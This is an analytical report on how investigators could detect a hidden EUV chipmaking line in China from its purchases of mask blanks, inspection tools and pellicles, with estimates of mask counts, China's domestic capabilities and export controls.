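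The risk is that these checks miss defects. If a chip needs ten EUV masks and each has on average 0.1 missed printable defects, the chance that at least one mask has a missed defect is about 63 per cent (1 − e⁻¹). If each mask holds a single large chip, the defect appears on every chip, and the operator may not discover it until finished chips fail their tests months later. The operator would then have to replace the mask and would lose the wafers exposed with it, but production could continue.

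With home-made blanks, however, the mask shop needs to know where the defects are before it writes the pattern. A DUV scan would reveal only the defects that disturb the surface. The operator could in principle put a bare multilayer in the scanner, print it at a dose where the resist only just responds, and look for spots on the wafer. But a 10-nanometre error in locating a spot on the wafer is a 40-nanometre error on the mask, which is comparable with the width of the absorber lines that have to cover the defect.

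Such a line would therefore benefit more from an actinic blank inspector than from an ACTIS. The blank inspector might also be easier to build, because dark-field scanning works with coarse pixels. A programme that had built its own scanner would already have experience with EUV light sources, multilayer mirrors and vacuum stages.

A competitive line comes closest to needing the full set of actinic tools. It has many masks in service, wants pellicles to protect its yield, and cannot give up a third of its scanner time to test wafers. At 3 nanometres and below, patterns shrink further below what DUV light can resolve. The need is still economic, since each tool replaces a slower or less reliable method. A hidden programme's claim to make advanced chips cheaply and in large numbers without actinic tools would be a reason to doubt its yields.

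### What an actinic tool is worth as evidence

Actinic inspection tools are about as specific to EUV as EUV mask blanks are, because DUV masks have no multilayer to inspect. In a country without declared scanners, research is the main innocent explanation for having either. However, a laboratory with access to a synchrotron has less need for a commercial machine that scans whole masks at production speed.

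The substitutes are much less specific to EUV. Lasertec (2022) lists one patterned-mask inspector for both EUV masks and the most advanced DUV masks, and KLA's Teron tools also serve both. An order for either could come from a DUV mask shop with no interest in EUV. One exception is a cheaper machine that Lasertec has sold since 2013. It finds, measures and removes particles on the back of an EUV mask, where the scanner's clamp grips it. A DUV mask shop would have little reason to buy it, but an EUV line could clean the backs of its masks by other means.

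An order for an actinic patterned-mask inspector would therefore be strong evidence of a hidden EUV line, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden line has a 20 per cent chance of ordering such a tool, and that a country with no hidden line and no declared scanners has a 1 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 20, so an order would raise an investigator's suspicion from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. If no order appeared, the suspicion would fall only to about 8 per cent. An active EUV research programme would make an innocent order more likely, so an order would then be weaker evidence.

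## How many masks a hidden EUV line needs

A hidden line can avoid buying an actinic inspector, but it can't print without masks, and every new mask uses up a blank. A line that prints ten times as many wafers needs about ten times as many scanners but far fewer than ten times as many blanks, because the number of masks depends mainly on the number of designs.

Hoya's *Information Technology Business* describes blanks as "not consumables" and ties sales growth to finer circuits and the number of designs, with only a weak link to chip sales. Akiki said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Mask Blanks Are Critical*, "Our demand is driven by tape outs, not wafers." A tape-out is the release of a finished design to the mask shop. He was talking about DUV blanks, but the same reasoning applies to EUV.

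Scanner purchases follow wafer output much more closely. TSMC printed 30 times as many EUV wafers in 2023 as in 2019 and had ten times as many scanners (Shilov 2024, *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*). The rest of the increase came from more wafers per scanner.

### The two formulas

The number of blanks that a line uses in a year is roughly

B = (D × L × C + R) / Y + T

where D is the number of designs, L is the number of EUV masks in one set, C is the number of copies of each mask, R is the number of replacements for worn masks, Y is the share of masks that turn out usable, and T is the number of blanks for tests. Dividing by Y assumes that a mask beyond repair takes its blank with it.

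The number of scanners is

S = W × L / E

where W is the number of wafers a month and E is the number of exposures that one scanner can make in a month. L appears in both formulas because each extra mask in the set also means one more exposure of every wafer. W affects the number of blanks only through wear.

### EUV layers per chip

The first 7-nanometre lines used EUV for only a few layers, and the number has grown with each generation. Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* gives the layer count for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The other counts come from TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024), which relays reports by TheElec and AnandTech.

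| Process | EUV layers |
|---|---|
| DRAM memory, Samsung and SK Hynix | 5 to 7 |
| TSMC 5 nm | up to 14 |
| Samsung 3 nm | 20 |
| TSMC 3 nm, first version | up to 25 |
| Samsung 2 nm | high 20s |
| Samsung 1.4 nm, planned for 2027 | over 30 |

An EUV layer can need more than one mask. TrendForce reports that TSMC splits some 3-nanometre layers over two EUV exposures, and Byrne writes in *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node* that a later version splits fewer. But Ezequiel Russell, who directs mask technology at Micron, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that, to his knowledge, every process in volume production printed each EUV layer in one exposure. A published count of 25 EUV layers might therefore mean 25 masks or a few more.

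### Yield, copies and wear

In the *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019), mask makers reported that 74 per cent of their EUV masks were usable, against about 94 per cent for masks of all kinds. A year later the EUV figure was 91 per cent (TMCnet, 2020). Only about ten firms answer the survey, so part of that rise may come from a change in which firms took part. A hidden mask shop would be new to EUV, so the 2019 figure is a better guess for it than the 2020 one, though it would do worse with poor blanks.

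Chipmakers keep spare copies of masks so that a scanner can keep printing while a mask is away for cleaning. Russell said Micron needs duplicates for this reason, and Levinson made the same point about the industry in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key To The Future* (2025). Neither said how many copies are needed, but the minimum is two of each mask.

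The best public estimate of mask life is in *Mask Contamination*, by the lithography analyst Frederick Chen, which combines published results from several chipmakers. Micron assumed that one particle lands on a mask without a pellicle every 20,000 wafers, and each particle requires a cleaning. Micron also found that some delicate patterns printed noticeably worse after ten cleanings. Ten cleanings at that rate give a mask life of about 200,000 wafers, so a mask in constant use at 1,500 wafers a day would need replacing at least twice a year.

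The ruthenium cap has survived ten times as many cleanings in the laboratory, but Micron was tracking the printed pattern, which degrades sooner. The particle rate is less certain. ASML's target was one particle every 10,000 wafers, and SK Hynix had earlier reported as many as one a day.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden line makes one AI chip with 20 EUV masks, keeps two copies of each mask, and has a mask yield of 74 per cent. The line needs 40 good masks, which would take about 54 blanks (40 / 0.74). A less capable mask shop with a yield of 60 per cent would need about 67.

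If the line prints 10,000 wafers a month, it makes 200,000 exposures. A scanner that prints 100 wafers an hour and runs 80 per cent of the time makes 57,600 exposures in a thirty-day month, so the line needs 3.5 scanners, rounded up to four. If each scanner printed Chen's 1,500 wafers a day, the line would need five.

Wear requires no extra masks in the first year. Each wafer passes under each mask once, so a single mask would take 20 months to reach 200,000 wafers, and two copies sharing the wafers would take 40. A mask spends only about 100 hours a month in the scanner, so the operator could clean it in the remaining time and do without spares. That would cut the order to 27 blanks, but one broken mask would then stop the line.

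A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 60 chips of the largest size, so this line would print about seven million a year, before losses to defects, and could do so with 54 mask blanks.

The next table varies one factor at a time. It includes one mask for every 200,000 wafers, rounded up, to account for wear, plus a spare. The slow scanner's speed of 20 wafers an hour and running time of 40 per cent are assumptions, since nobody has published the speed of China's prototype.

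| Case | Wafers a month | Scanners | Blanks in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10,000 | 4 | 54 |
| Mask yield of 91 per cent | 10,000 | 4 | 44 |
| Mask yield of 30 per cent | 10,000 | 4 | 133 |
| Four designs a year | 10,000 | 4 | 216 |
| Ten times the wafers | 100,000 | 35 | 189 |
| One particle a day from each scanner | 10,000 | 4 | 243 |
| One slow home-built scanner | 290 | 1 | 54 |
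| Slow scanner, EUV for five layers only | 1,150 | 1 | 14 |

Making ten times as many wafers takes nine times as many scanners but only three and a half times as many blanks, and all the extra blanks replace worn masks. At a smaller scale, the number of blanks needed depends more on redesigns than on wafer output. Introducing four new chips a year quadruples the blank order, but a revision that changes five of the 20 EUV masks adds only 14 blanks.

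The particle case assumes SK Hynix's worst rate, one particle per scanner per day, and one cleaning per particle. Four scanners would then add 1,460 particles a year, or 73 per layer, enough to wear out seven masks per layer. Home-built scanners may well be dirty, but a slow one exposes few wafers, and the line would have only one. At the same daily rate, each of its 20 masks would need about 18 cleanings a year, and the order would rise from 54 blanks to about 81.

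### Test masks

The table leaves out test masks, which could outnumber the production masks at first. If the line prints three test chips before its product, with 20 masks each and no spares, it needs another 81 blanks at the same yield. Akiki said blanks have to be ready a couple of years before a new process reaches volume production. A hidden line might therefore place its largest orders well before it makes a useful number of chips.

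Engineers running a process they already knew on a diverted ASML scanner would need fewer tests. Those using a home-built scanner would need more, because they would be debugging the scanner and the process together, but they could do much of that with a few simple masks.

### Pellicles follow the wafers

Pellicles wear out much faster than masks, so a line that uses them must keep buying or making them in proportion to its output. Russell told Semiconductor Engineering that carbon-nanotube pellicles, a newer type, last fewer than 10,000 exposures. At that rate, the example line's 200,000 exposures a month would use up at least 240 pellicles a year, more than four times its number of blanks. SemiWiki cites a report that EUV pellicles need replacing every three or four days. According to Shilov, TSMC claims its own pellicles last four times as long as commercial ones.

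Pellicle purchases would thus be a better guide to the size of a line than blank purchases, if the line bought pellicles. Micron does not use them because they absorb too much light, and its memory chips tolerate some defects. Levinson thought that the maker of an 800-square-millimetre graphics chip would probably want pellicles. A hidden AI chip line therefore has a stronger reason than Micron to use them, but it could still accept the losses from defects and buy none.

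### How many blanks the world uses

The survey count of 2,185 EUV masks in 2018 is too old to help much, and surveys can miss masks made inside chip companies. Chan-UK Jeon of Tekscend, who used to run mask development at Samsung, said in 2025 that chipmakers' own mask shops make most EUV masks and that market figures somewhat underrepresent them.

Another method is to divide the value of the market by the average price, but the market estimates are poor. QYResearch's *EUV Mask Blanks* puts the 2024 market at $259 million, while DQIndia's *EUV mask blanks market size to reach USD 1.36bn by 2031* puts it at $591 million, which is MarketPublishers' figure for 2025. Two copies of the QYResearch report give different values for the European market in 2024, $18.3 million and $28.7 million. *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* forecasts $1,529 million in 2032 after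 growth of 11.9 per cent a year, which implies about $700 million in 2025.

AGC's 2024 sales were 40 billion yen, so if Hoya is the larger supplier, the whole market was worth more than 80 billion yen, or about $530 million. In 2020 AGC set a target of at least 40 billion yen in sales and half the market by 2025, which implies a market of about the same size. If TheElec is right that Hoya has over 70 per cent of the market, the total was at least $880 million.

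Since only the best grades cost around $100,000, the average price may be anywhere from $30,000 to $100,000. Dividing the range of market values by these prices gives about 5,000 to 30,000 blanks a year. The bottom of that range is too low, because Samsung alone expects to use about 5,500 in 2026. TSMC had 56 per cent of the world's EUV scanners in 2024, according to Shilov. If blank use roughly follows scanner numbers, and Samsung owned all the other scanners, the world would use about 12,500 blanks a year. Samsung shares those scanners with Intel, Micron and SK Hynix, so the real figure is probably higher. A reasonable estimate is 15,000 a year, though it could be off by a factor of two either way.

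Replacing worn masks accounts for few of the 15,000 blanks. ASML counts 314 scanners in operation. At 1,500 wafers a day each, they make about 172 million exposures a year. If each mask lasts for 200,000 wafers, about 860 masks wear out a year, or roughly 6 per cent of the total. Levinson lists short mask life among the reasons EUV mask numbers are rising, so the true share may be larger. But most blanks must go into new designs, spare copies and development, as Hoya's description of its business implies.

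### A small share of a volatile market

The example line's 54 blanks are about 0.4 per cent of world use, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. Even the 243 blanks of the dirtiest case are less than 2 per cent. Ordinary swings in demand are many times larger. Hoya's *FY24 Q4 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records that demand for EUV blanks dropped sharply in the 2023 financial year as customers ran down their stocks, then recovered quickly the next year. In the first three months of 2025, Hoya's sales of semiconductor blanks, EUV and DUV together, were nearly 40 per cent higher than a year earlier.

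Nobody could detect a hidden line from total sales figures, so investigators would have to trace individual blanks to their users. Chipmakers' stocks are a weak point, because 54 blanks are about 1 per cent of what Samsung uses in a year.

A traced order for blanks would be good evidence that a line exists or is being prepared, but weak evidence of its size. In the table, a line needs 54 blanks whether it has one slow scanner printing 290 wafers a month or four fast ones together printing 10,000. Investigators could estimate the maximum output from mask wear, but two copies of each mask last for about 400,000 wafers, more than three times what even the larger line prints in a year. To tell the two lines apart, they would need evidence that grows with output, such as purchases of pellicles or resist.

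The line would also place few orders that could be detected. After its first 54 production blanks, the example line needs no more until it changes its chip. Those 54 weigh some 17 kilograms without packaging, at about 0.3 kilograms each. If each order had a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, one order a year would give about a 49 per cent chance of discovery over three years (1 − 0.8³). Monthly orders, which the line might need for pellicles, would make discovery almost certain. A single order for three years' supply would keep the chance at 20 per cent.

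## China's own blanks, mask writers and inspection tools

An investigator looking for a hidden EUV line may have only one or two small foreign orders to find, and would have none if Chinese firms could supply the line. In late 2026 no Chinese firm seems able to supply EUV blanks, multi-beam mask writers or actinic inspection tools, though some are closer than others.

Claims about Chinese chip equipment range from physics experiments to machines in daily use, so it helps to sort them into four grades. A laboratory result shows that something works when its builders operate it. An announced product has a name and a seller. In a customer trial, a chipmaker or mask shop tests the product. In routine supply, customers buy it for production.

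*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Chinese local governments, universities and firms have strong incentives to exaggerate, because good news wins them recognition and money from Beijing. People running a secret programme, by contrast, have an incentive to hide their progress, as the Shenzhen prototype shows. Public claims therefore probably overstate the open work and leave out any secret work.

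### What a Chinese mask shop buys abroad

Guanshi Technology's reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) is the most detailed public account of China's dependence on imports. Guanshi, a Nanjing company that makes parts for displays, is building a mask shop in Ningbo and wants to raise up to 700 million yuan, partly to finish it. The exchange asked it to justify the project, and Guanshi answered in March with a list of its machines.

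Guanshi had bought 31 main production machines, all from abroad, for 1.2 billion yuan (about $170 million). They include three mask writers, six inspection tools, six measuring machines and two instruments that simulate the image a mask will print. Delivery takes 18 to 48 months. Guanshi also buys its blanks and pellicles from Japanese and South Korean firms, and reports that its Chinese competitors use much the same suppliers.

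Guanshi started construction in October 2023 with managers who had worked in mask shops at TSMC and at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. By February 2026 it was selling masks for 65-nanometre and older chips, a customer was testing its 55-nanometre masks, and engineers were setting up its 28-nanometre tools. Of the 21.9 million yuan it had earned from masks, less than 4 per cent came from masks for 65 nanometres and below. Even so, Guanshi considers itself ahead of the other listed Chinese mask makers, which mostly produce masks for 180-nanometre chips or older.

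SMIC makes its most advanced masks itself, so these companies are not the best guide to what China can do. SMIC has produced 7-nanometre chips on DUV scanners, which CSIS attributes to China's stockpiling of ASML machines before the restrictions. It therefore has access to masks much finer than Guanshi's, and its mask shop probably also uses imported tools. Guanshi says Chinese firms supply about 3 per cent of the country's high-end masks, which is hard to reconcile with SMIC making its own unless the figure covers only masks that chipmakers buy from others.

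Guanshi also cites a forecast that Chinese firms will supply 40 to 45 per cent of the country's masks by 2030, but less than 5 per cent of the most advanced ones, EUV masks in particular. Guanshi is raising money to replace imports, so it benefits from describing a large gap in domestic supply. The forecast implies that someone in China will be using EUV masks in 2030, but this is more likely to be careless market research than a sign of a hidden scanner.

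### Blanks: a small DUV business and some defect research

The clearest Chinese move into blanks is by Fusion New Material, a Changzhou company that mainly makes conductive paste for solar cells. In September 2025 it agreed to buy the blank business of South Korea's SK Enpulse for 68 billion won ($49 million), according to Tang (2025), *China's Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material*. Fusion would buy it jointly with an investment firm and hold at least 95 per cent. The sale appears to have gone through, since The Asia Business Daily's *SKC to Merge with SK Enpulse, Focusing on High-Value-Added Semiconductor Back-End Processes* listed blanks in October among the businesses that SK Enpulse had sold.

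SK Enpulse developed its blank in 2022 and was giving samples to potential customers in early 2023, according to *SK Enpulse develops blank mask used in chip production* (Kang, 2023). Kang expected testing to take a long time. By the time of the sale, Fusion claimed that the blanks had passed tests at several chip plants and independent customers in South Korea, Taiwan and mainland China, and were in mass production.

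Production appears to be very small, judging by sales. The business had revenue of 4.3 million yuan (about $600,000) in 2024, and its loss was larger than its revenue. At roughly $10,000 for an advanced DUV blank, that would be about 60 blanks, or several hundred if most were cheaper grades. This is routine supply in the sense that customers are paying for the product, but it would not replace many imports. Tang notes that China relies almost entirely on Japan for high-end blanks for 193-nanometre lithography.

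Nothing in the reports on the sale suggests that SK Enpulse had an EUV blank. Its DUV experience would help Fusion develop one, but S&S Tech also had DUV experience and has spent about six years on EUV blanks without reaching volume production. At that pace, a Chinese firm that started in 2026 would reach the same point in about 2032.

Market listings of Chinese blank makers may be unreliable. MarketPublishers' *Global Blank Mask (Photomask Substrates) Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* lists two Chinese firms, Fusion and Shenzhen Longtu Photomask, among the main producers. But Guanshi describes Longtu as a mask maker that buys its materials from much the same suppliers as other mask makers, so its inclusion may come from confusing masks with blanks. Neither firm seems to have announced an EUV blank.

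Chinese research institutes have studied the main difficulty, defects in the multilayer. In *Research on Mask Defect Inspection and Compensation Techniques in Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) review their own and others' work at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The review covers computer models of defective masks, ways to find the defects, and compensation, in which the mask maker changes the absorber pattern around a defect so that the image on the wafer is nearly correct.

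This is a laboratory result, and much of it is modelling. It would still be useful to a hidden line with poor blanks, because compensation can correct for some defects that the absorber cannot cover. But the mask maker has to know each defect's position and size, which again requires inspection with EUV light.

Coating an EUV mask blank is easier than keeping its defects low, so outsiders need a defect count to judge how close China is to making usable blanks. No Chinese institute or company seems to have published one for a full-size EUV blank.

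### Why the Xizhi machine is not a mask writer

In August 2025 Chinese media celebrated an electron-beam machine named Xizhi, after the calligrapher Wang Xizhi. According to Wang's *China unveils e-beam lithography machine with precision near ASML's High-NA EUV*, the trade publication DigiTimes called it China's first domestically developed commercial electron-beam lithography tool. The Hangzhou city government, which promoted the machine, claimed a line width of 8 nanometres and a precision of 0.6 nanometres. According to CSIS, the machine was just entering application testing.

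Xizhi draws circuits directly on the wafer with a focused beam of electrons. It needs no mask, which makes it useful for research and prototypes, where designs change often and a mask for each version would be expensive. In *Technological Evolution and Future Development Trends of Electron Beam Lithography*, Guo, Wang and colleagues call the technique indispensable for making nanometre-scale patterns. They work mostly at quantum research institutes, where researchers need a few very small devices rather than millions of chips.

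A mask writer also scans electrons over resist, and CSIS lists mask making among the uses of electron-beam lithography. The question is whether a machine like Xizhi could do the job in a reasonable time. Its beam current is not public, but 1 nanoampere is a typical order of magnitude for drawing very fine lines with a single round beam. With a resist that needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a pattern that exposes half the area, the times are:

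- Mask, 130 cm²: 130 × 100 µC × ½ = 6.5 millicoulombs, or 75 days at 1 nanoampere
- Wafer, 707 cm²: 707 × 100 µC × ½ = 35 millicoulombs, or 409 days at 1 nanoampere

The first figure means Xizhi could not serve as an ordinary mask writer. A late-model VSB writer can deliver up to 700 times as much current. An operator could turn up Xizhi's current, but the electrons would then repel one another more strongly and widen the spot. The second figure is for one layer of one wafer, so a hidden programme could not use Xizhi to make chips in quantity without masks.

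Accuracy would also suffer. A modern mask writer places features to within about a nanometre across the plate, and few machines could maintain that accuracy for weeks while the temperature and the beam drift. The advertised 0.6 nanometres may describe how finely Xizhi steers its beam over a small area, which is easier.

Some Chinese firms sell mask writers, but these use lasers and suit coarser patterns than EUV masks require. No Chinese company seems to have announced a VSB or multi-beam electron-beam mask writer. This gap matters less than the one in blanks, because China already has imported writers. Guanshi received its first electron-beam machine in July 2024 and one for 28-nanometre masks in December 2025, and SMIC's mask shop must have finer ones than Guanshi's older machines. A hidden line making 7-nanometre chips could probably use one of SMIC's writers.

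### Inspection at the Shanghai synchrotron

China's strongest result is in inspection with EUV light. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *基于同步辐射极紫外光源的掩模缺陷表征技术*, describe a station at the Shanghai Synchrotron Radiation Facility that can search a standard six-inch EUV mask for defects and examine them in detail. Most of them work at the facility, so this is a laboratory result reported by the station's builders. They call synchrotrons a "strategic choice" for China, because Lasertec dominates the market for commercial inspection tools and US export rules bar China from buying one type of EUV source that such tools use.

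Like a blank inspection tool, the station searches for scattered light. The signal is faint because the spot of light is up to about a millimetre wide, while a defect is only tens of nanometres wide. A 50-nanometre defect covers one part in 400 million of a square millimetre. The software therefore compares neighbouring signals and flags places to examine where the match between them changes suddenly.

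To examine that place, the station uses a zone plate, a disc of fine rings that focuses EUV light as a lens focuses visible light. The smallest half-pitch it can resolve (the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and spaces) is roughly

R = λ / (2 × NA × (1 + σ))

where λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture on the mask side, and σ runs from 0 for a single beam of light to 1 for light from the full range of angles. The present zone plate has an NA of 0.125. With a single beam the formula gives 54 nanometres, close to the 48 that the team has measured. A larger plate with an NA of 0.156 and the full range of angles would give about 22, which makes the design target of 20 nanometres look optimistic but not absurd.

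| Station | Country | Half-pitch resolved on the mask |
|---|---|---|
| SHARP | United States | 22 nm |
| Micro-CSM | Japan | 30 nm |
| RESCAN | Switzerland | 34 nm |
| Shanghai | China | 48 nm (design: 20 nm) |

The Shanghai station has therefore not caught up with SHARP, which opened in 2013, but it can only just resolve the 52-nanometre lines of a standard EUV mask. That may be enough for a small programme, since SHARP and RESCAN were also built for research. The bigger uncertainty is whether the station can search a whole mask reliably. Zhang and colleagues don't report the two figures a mask shop would ask for first, the scan time and the share of known defects the station finds.

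They also report that the Shanghai facility is building a compact accelerator to produce EUV light. South Korea's Pohang Accelerator Laboratory finished one in 2022, with a main ring about 40 metres around, which Zhang and colleagues consider too large for industry. A Swiss design called COSAMI would fit in 12 by 5 metres, but nobody has built it. A machine of that size could stand beside a mask shop, so the shop would not have to share a national research facility.

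### Why a weak source can be enough

An inspection tool needs far less light than a scanner because it only has to collect enough photons from each part of the mask to distinguish a defect from random noise. If the camera detects 1,000 photons per pixel, the random variation is about 3 per cent. The previous actinic example has about 34 trillion pixels, each 20 nanometres wide. If one photon in a hundred reaches the camera, the source must supply 3.4 × 10¹⁸ photons, or about 50 joules of EUV light.

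A 400-watt scanner source emits 50 joules in an eighth of a second. The COSAMI design would deliver about 20 milliwatts in a very narrow band of wavelengths, so it would need about 42 minutes to deliver the same energy. Even if the energy estimate is a hundred times too low, it would need less than three days per mask. That would be fast enough for a hidden line that makes 70 masks a year, and the camera, stage or software might well limit the speed more than the light source does.

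Chinese teams also work on plasma sources, which are smaller than any synchrotron. In a discharge source, an electric current heats tin until it emits EUV light. Hutcheson (2025), in *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, judges this type cost-effective for inspection but not for lithography. Only one EUV scanner ever shipped with such a source, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011. Hutcheson calls China's version 15-year-old Western technology, 20 times less powerful, and "little more than a lightbulb".

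A low-power EUV source may be enough for an inspection tool if it is bright for its size. If Hutcheson's factor of 20 refers to a 400-watt scanner source, the Chinese source produces about 20 watts. If that light comes from a spot of one square millimetre and spreads over a hemisphere, its brightness is about 3 watts per square millimetre per steradian, compared with 400 for Lasertec's source. The usable light would be about 3 milliwatts, and delivering the 50 joules would take over four hours. A more compact plasma would perform better, while a dirtier or less steady one would perform worse.

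Zhang and colleagues credit the Harbin Institute of Technology with solving key problems of the discharge source, but consider the source far from commercial use. The plasma drifts, which makes the power unsteady and the light less pure, and tin droplets can land on the mask. Zhang's group is building the competing synchrotron option, so it has some incentive to stress these faults, though drift and debris are well-known problems of tin plasmas.

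The Shanghai optics institute is trying another method, in which a laser hits tin. Asia Times relays Chinese media reports that a team there led by Lin Nan, a former ASML engineer, has built the country's first platform for studying EUV light from such a source. The platform fires a solid-state laser with a wavelength of one micrometre at solid tin. Commentators have presented the work as a way around ASML's carbon dioxide lasers and patents. Qiu Yanfang, a Chinese writer quoted in the article, cautions that mass production is a long way off.

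Lin's platform may be closer to an inspection source than to a scanner source. Like Lasertec's inspector, it fires infrared laser light at tin, but its target is solid, while Lasertec's is a spinning liquid that renews itself. A solid target wears away under the laser and throws off debris, so the platform would need a way to deal with both before it could run for hours beside a clean mask. It is still a laboratory result, and the reports concern lithography, not mask inspection.

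The obvious candidate to build a domestic inspection tool is SiCarrier, a Shenzhen equipment maker backed by Huawei. CSIS says it is reportedly developing machines for 28-nanometre production and hiring aggressively from foreign competitors, but mentions no tool for EUV masks. SiCarrier has the staff and political support for such a project, which makes it worth watching but is not evidence that it has a product.

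### How long a prototype takes: the DUV scanner

China's immersion DUV scanner is the best recent measure of how fast a difficult domestic machine gets from prototype to use. In July 2026 Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard (2026), cited one person familiar with the matter as saying that China had begun mass-producing the scanner and that the manufacturer was the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier, and from the older scanner maker SMEE. The technology publication The Information reported a target of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

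"Mass production" overstates this. The source told Reuters that the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. The Information expected the first deliveries in 2026 to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial deployment, which is about right. On the four-grade scale, the scanner is in customer trials with routine supply planned.

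Yuliangsheng started in 2022 and had a prototype in testing in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, it had reportedly delivered three machines to chip plants for tests by late that year, and the aim was to put the scanner into a production line from 2027. That would be about two years after the first tests and five years after the company was founded. The machine resembles an ASML model from 2008. The five years leave out much of the preparation, because SMEE had worked on lithography for about two decades.

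If a Chinese firm began trials of an actinic inspector or a multi-beam writer in a mask shop in 2027, the tool would be in routine use by about 2029 at the same pace. No such machine has appeared in public. A new company starting in late 2026 would reach production use in 2031 or 2032. It might take longer, because fewer Chinese engineers have worked on these tools than on DUV scanners.

For a hidden line, though, the earlier date matters more. A chipmaker will not put an unreliable scanner into a plant that makes thousands of wafers a day, but a mask shop that makes 70 masks a year needs only one writer and one inspector, and it could start using them during trials with the manufacturer's engineers on site. The DUV timetable therefore probably overstates the wait by a year or two.

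The scanner is domestic but still depends on foreign suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that many of its critical components come from Japan, and that supplier delays limited output to about five machines in 2026. A Chinese mask writer or inspection tool might also need imported lenses, stages or detectors. Investigators would then have to look for these parts, which are harder to recognise than a complete machine and have more innocent uses.

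### The state of the evidence

The table covers public evidence only, and a secret programme could be further ahead.

| Item | Best evidence of domestic capability | Remaining gap | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask blanks | Laboratory: research on EUV multilayer defects in Shanghai (Cheng and colleagues). Routine supply, on a very small scale: DUV blanks from the business Fusion agreed to buy (Tang) | No announced EUV blank and no known defect count for a Chinese one | 2022 (research); September 2025 (purchase) |
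| Mask writers | Announced product entering trials: Xizhi, which draws on wafers (CSIS) | No announced VSB or multi-beam mask writer; Guanshi imports all its writers | August 2025 (Xizhi); March 2026 (Guanshi's imports) |
| Mask inspection | Laboratory: Shanghai synchrotron station, 48 nm resolved on EUV masks (Zhang and colleagues) | No published scan time or detection rate, no commercial tool, compact source unfinished | August 2025 |

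## Who would notice an order: suppliers, export licences and reporting under an agreement

No Chinese firm openly sells EUV blanks, multi-beam mask writers or actinic inspection tools, so a hidden line in China would probably need to get at least some of them from abroad. Such a purchase is useful evidence only if someone notices it, understands what it means and reports it. The seller is in the best position to notice. Governments mostly know only what exporters write on licence applications, and no international body collects what sellers notice or what those applications contain.

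### What the seller learns

A blank supplier learns most about an order before it ships anything, because the buyer has to choose an absorber and a resist, set a limit on defects, and give a quantity and delivery dates. Sales staff at Hoya or AGC could probably tell from these details whether the buyer was a laboratory or a chip plant. Blanks need no installation, and the customer can pattern, use or scrap them without telling the supplier. After delivery, the supplier hears from the customer again only if the customer complains or reorders.

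The supplier knows which plate went to which customer. It measures where the buried defects are on each plate and passes on their positions, so it must already track individual plates.

The maker of a mask writer deals with its customer for much longer. Delivery can take years, and the maker's engineers then install the writer and write test masks until it meets the contract. At Guanshi's mask shop, engineers were still setting up the 28-nanometre tools two months after the writer arrived. Engineers on site may see the neighbouring machines and the plates waiting to be written. An EUV blank is easy to recognise because it has a metallic film on both sides, while the back of a DUV blank is clear glass.

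The operator could hide EUV plates during these visits, and the sale of a mask writer is weak evidence of EUV work because DUV mask shops buy the same machines.

An actinic inspection tool is different because the order alone shows that the buyer has EUV blanks or masks to inspect. Lasertec also stays in contact with the customer after installation. The light source in its patterned-mask inspector uses only about 1.5 kilograms of tin a year, which anyone can buy, but replacements for the mirrors and other parts that wear out probably come only from Lasertec.

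The operator of an undeclared EUV line reorders mask blanks when starting a new design, but buys a mask writer or inspection tool once and then needs service for years. Both the repeat orders and the service visits can expose the line. Suppose an engineer visits every three months, and each visit has a 5 per cent chance that the engineer notices something and reports it. The chance of discovery over three years is then about 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²), close to the 49 per cent estimated earlier for one blank order a year with a 20 per cent chance of discovery each time. The percentages are guesses, but they show that buying one machine that needs regular service can be about as likely to lead to discovery as ordering blanks repeatedly.

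US export officials already count on toolmakers' staff to help notice diverted equipment. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export licensing agency, answered a commenter who feared that Chinese chip plants would resell equipment, or whole production lines, to makers of military products. The agency replied that such transfers already need its authorization, that equipment exporters typically have staff on site to help operate the machines, and that some licences require a Chinese import certificate. It gave no figures for how often staff had noticed a diversion. Staff at a mask shop would see only the mask tools and could not easily tell where the finished masks went.

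If mask-tool makers monitor their machines online, as ASML does with its scanners, they may also see how heavily customers use them. A customer with something to hide could refuse the connection, but that might make the seller suspicious. Intermediary companies are a bigger problem, because a blank supplier that sells to a distributor may never learn who used the blanks, whereas a toolmaker has to send engineers to wherever the machine is.

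### Export rules for mask items

The main suppliers' home countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on a list of goods with both civil and military uses. Each member writes the list into its own law and issues its own export licences. Changes to the list need consensus, and Russia is a member, which helps explain why the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have added national rules on chipmaking since 2022.

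EUV mask blanks have their own export control entry, 3B001.j. The US version, reproduced in *Annex a ECCN categories*, a copy of the list from the technology distributor Westcon-Comstor, covers blanks that have a molybdenum and silicon multilayer, are specially designed for EUV lithography and comply with SEMI Standard P37, an industry specification for EUV blanks. Any blank that Hoya or AGC sells to chipmakers should meet that description, but one made to a different specification for a home-built scanner might not.

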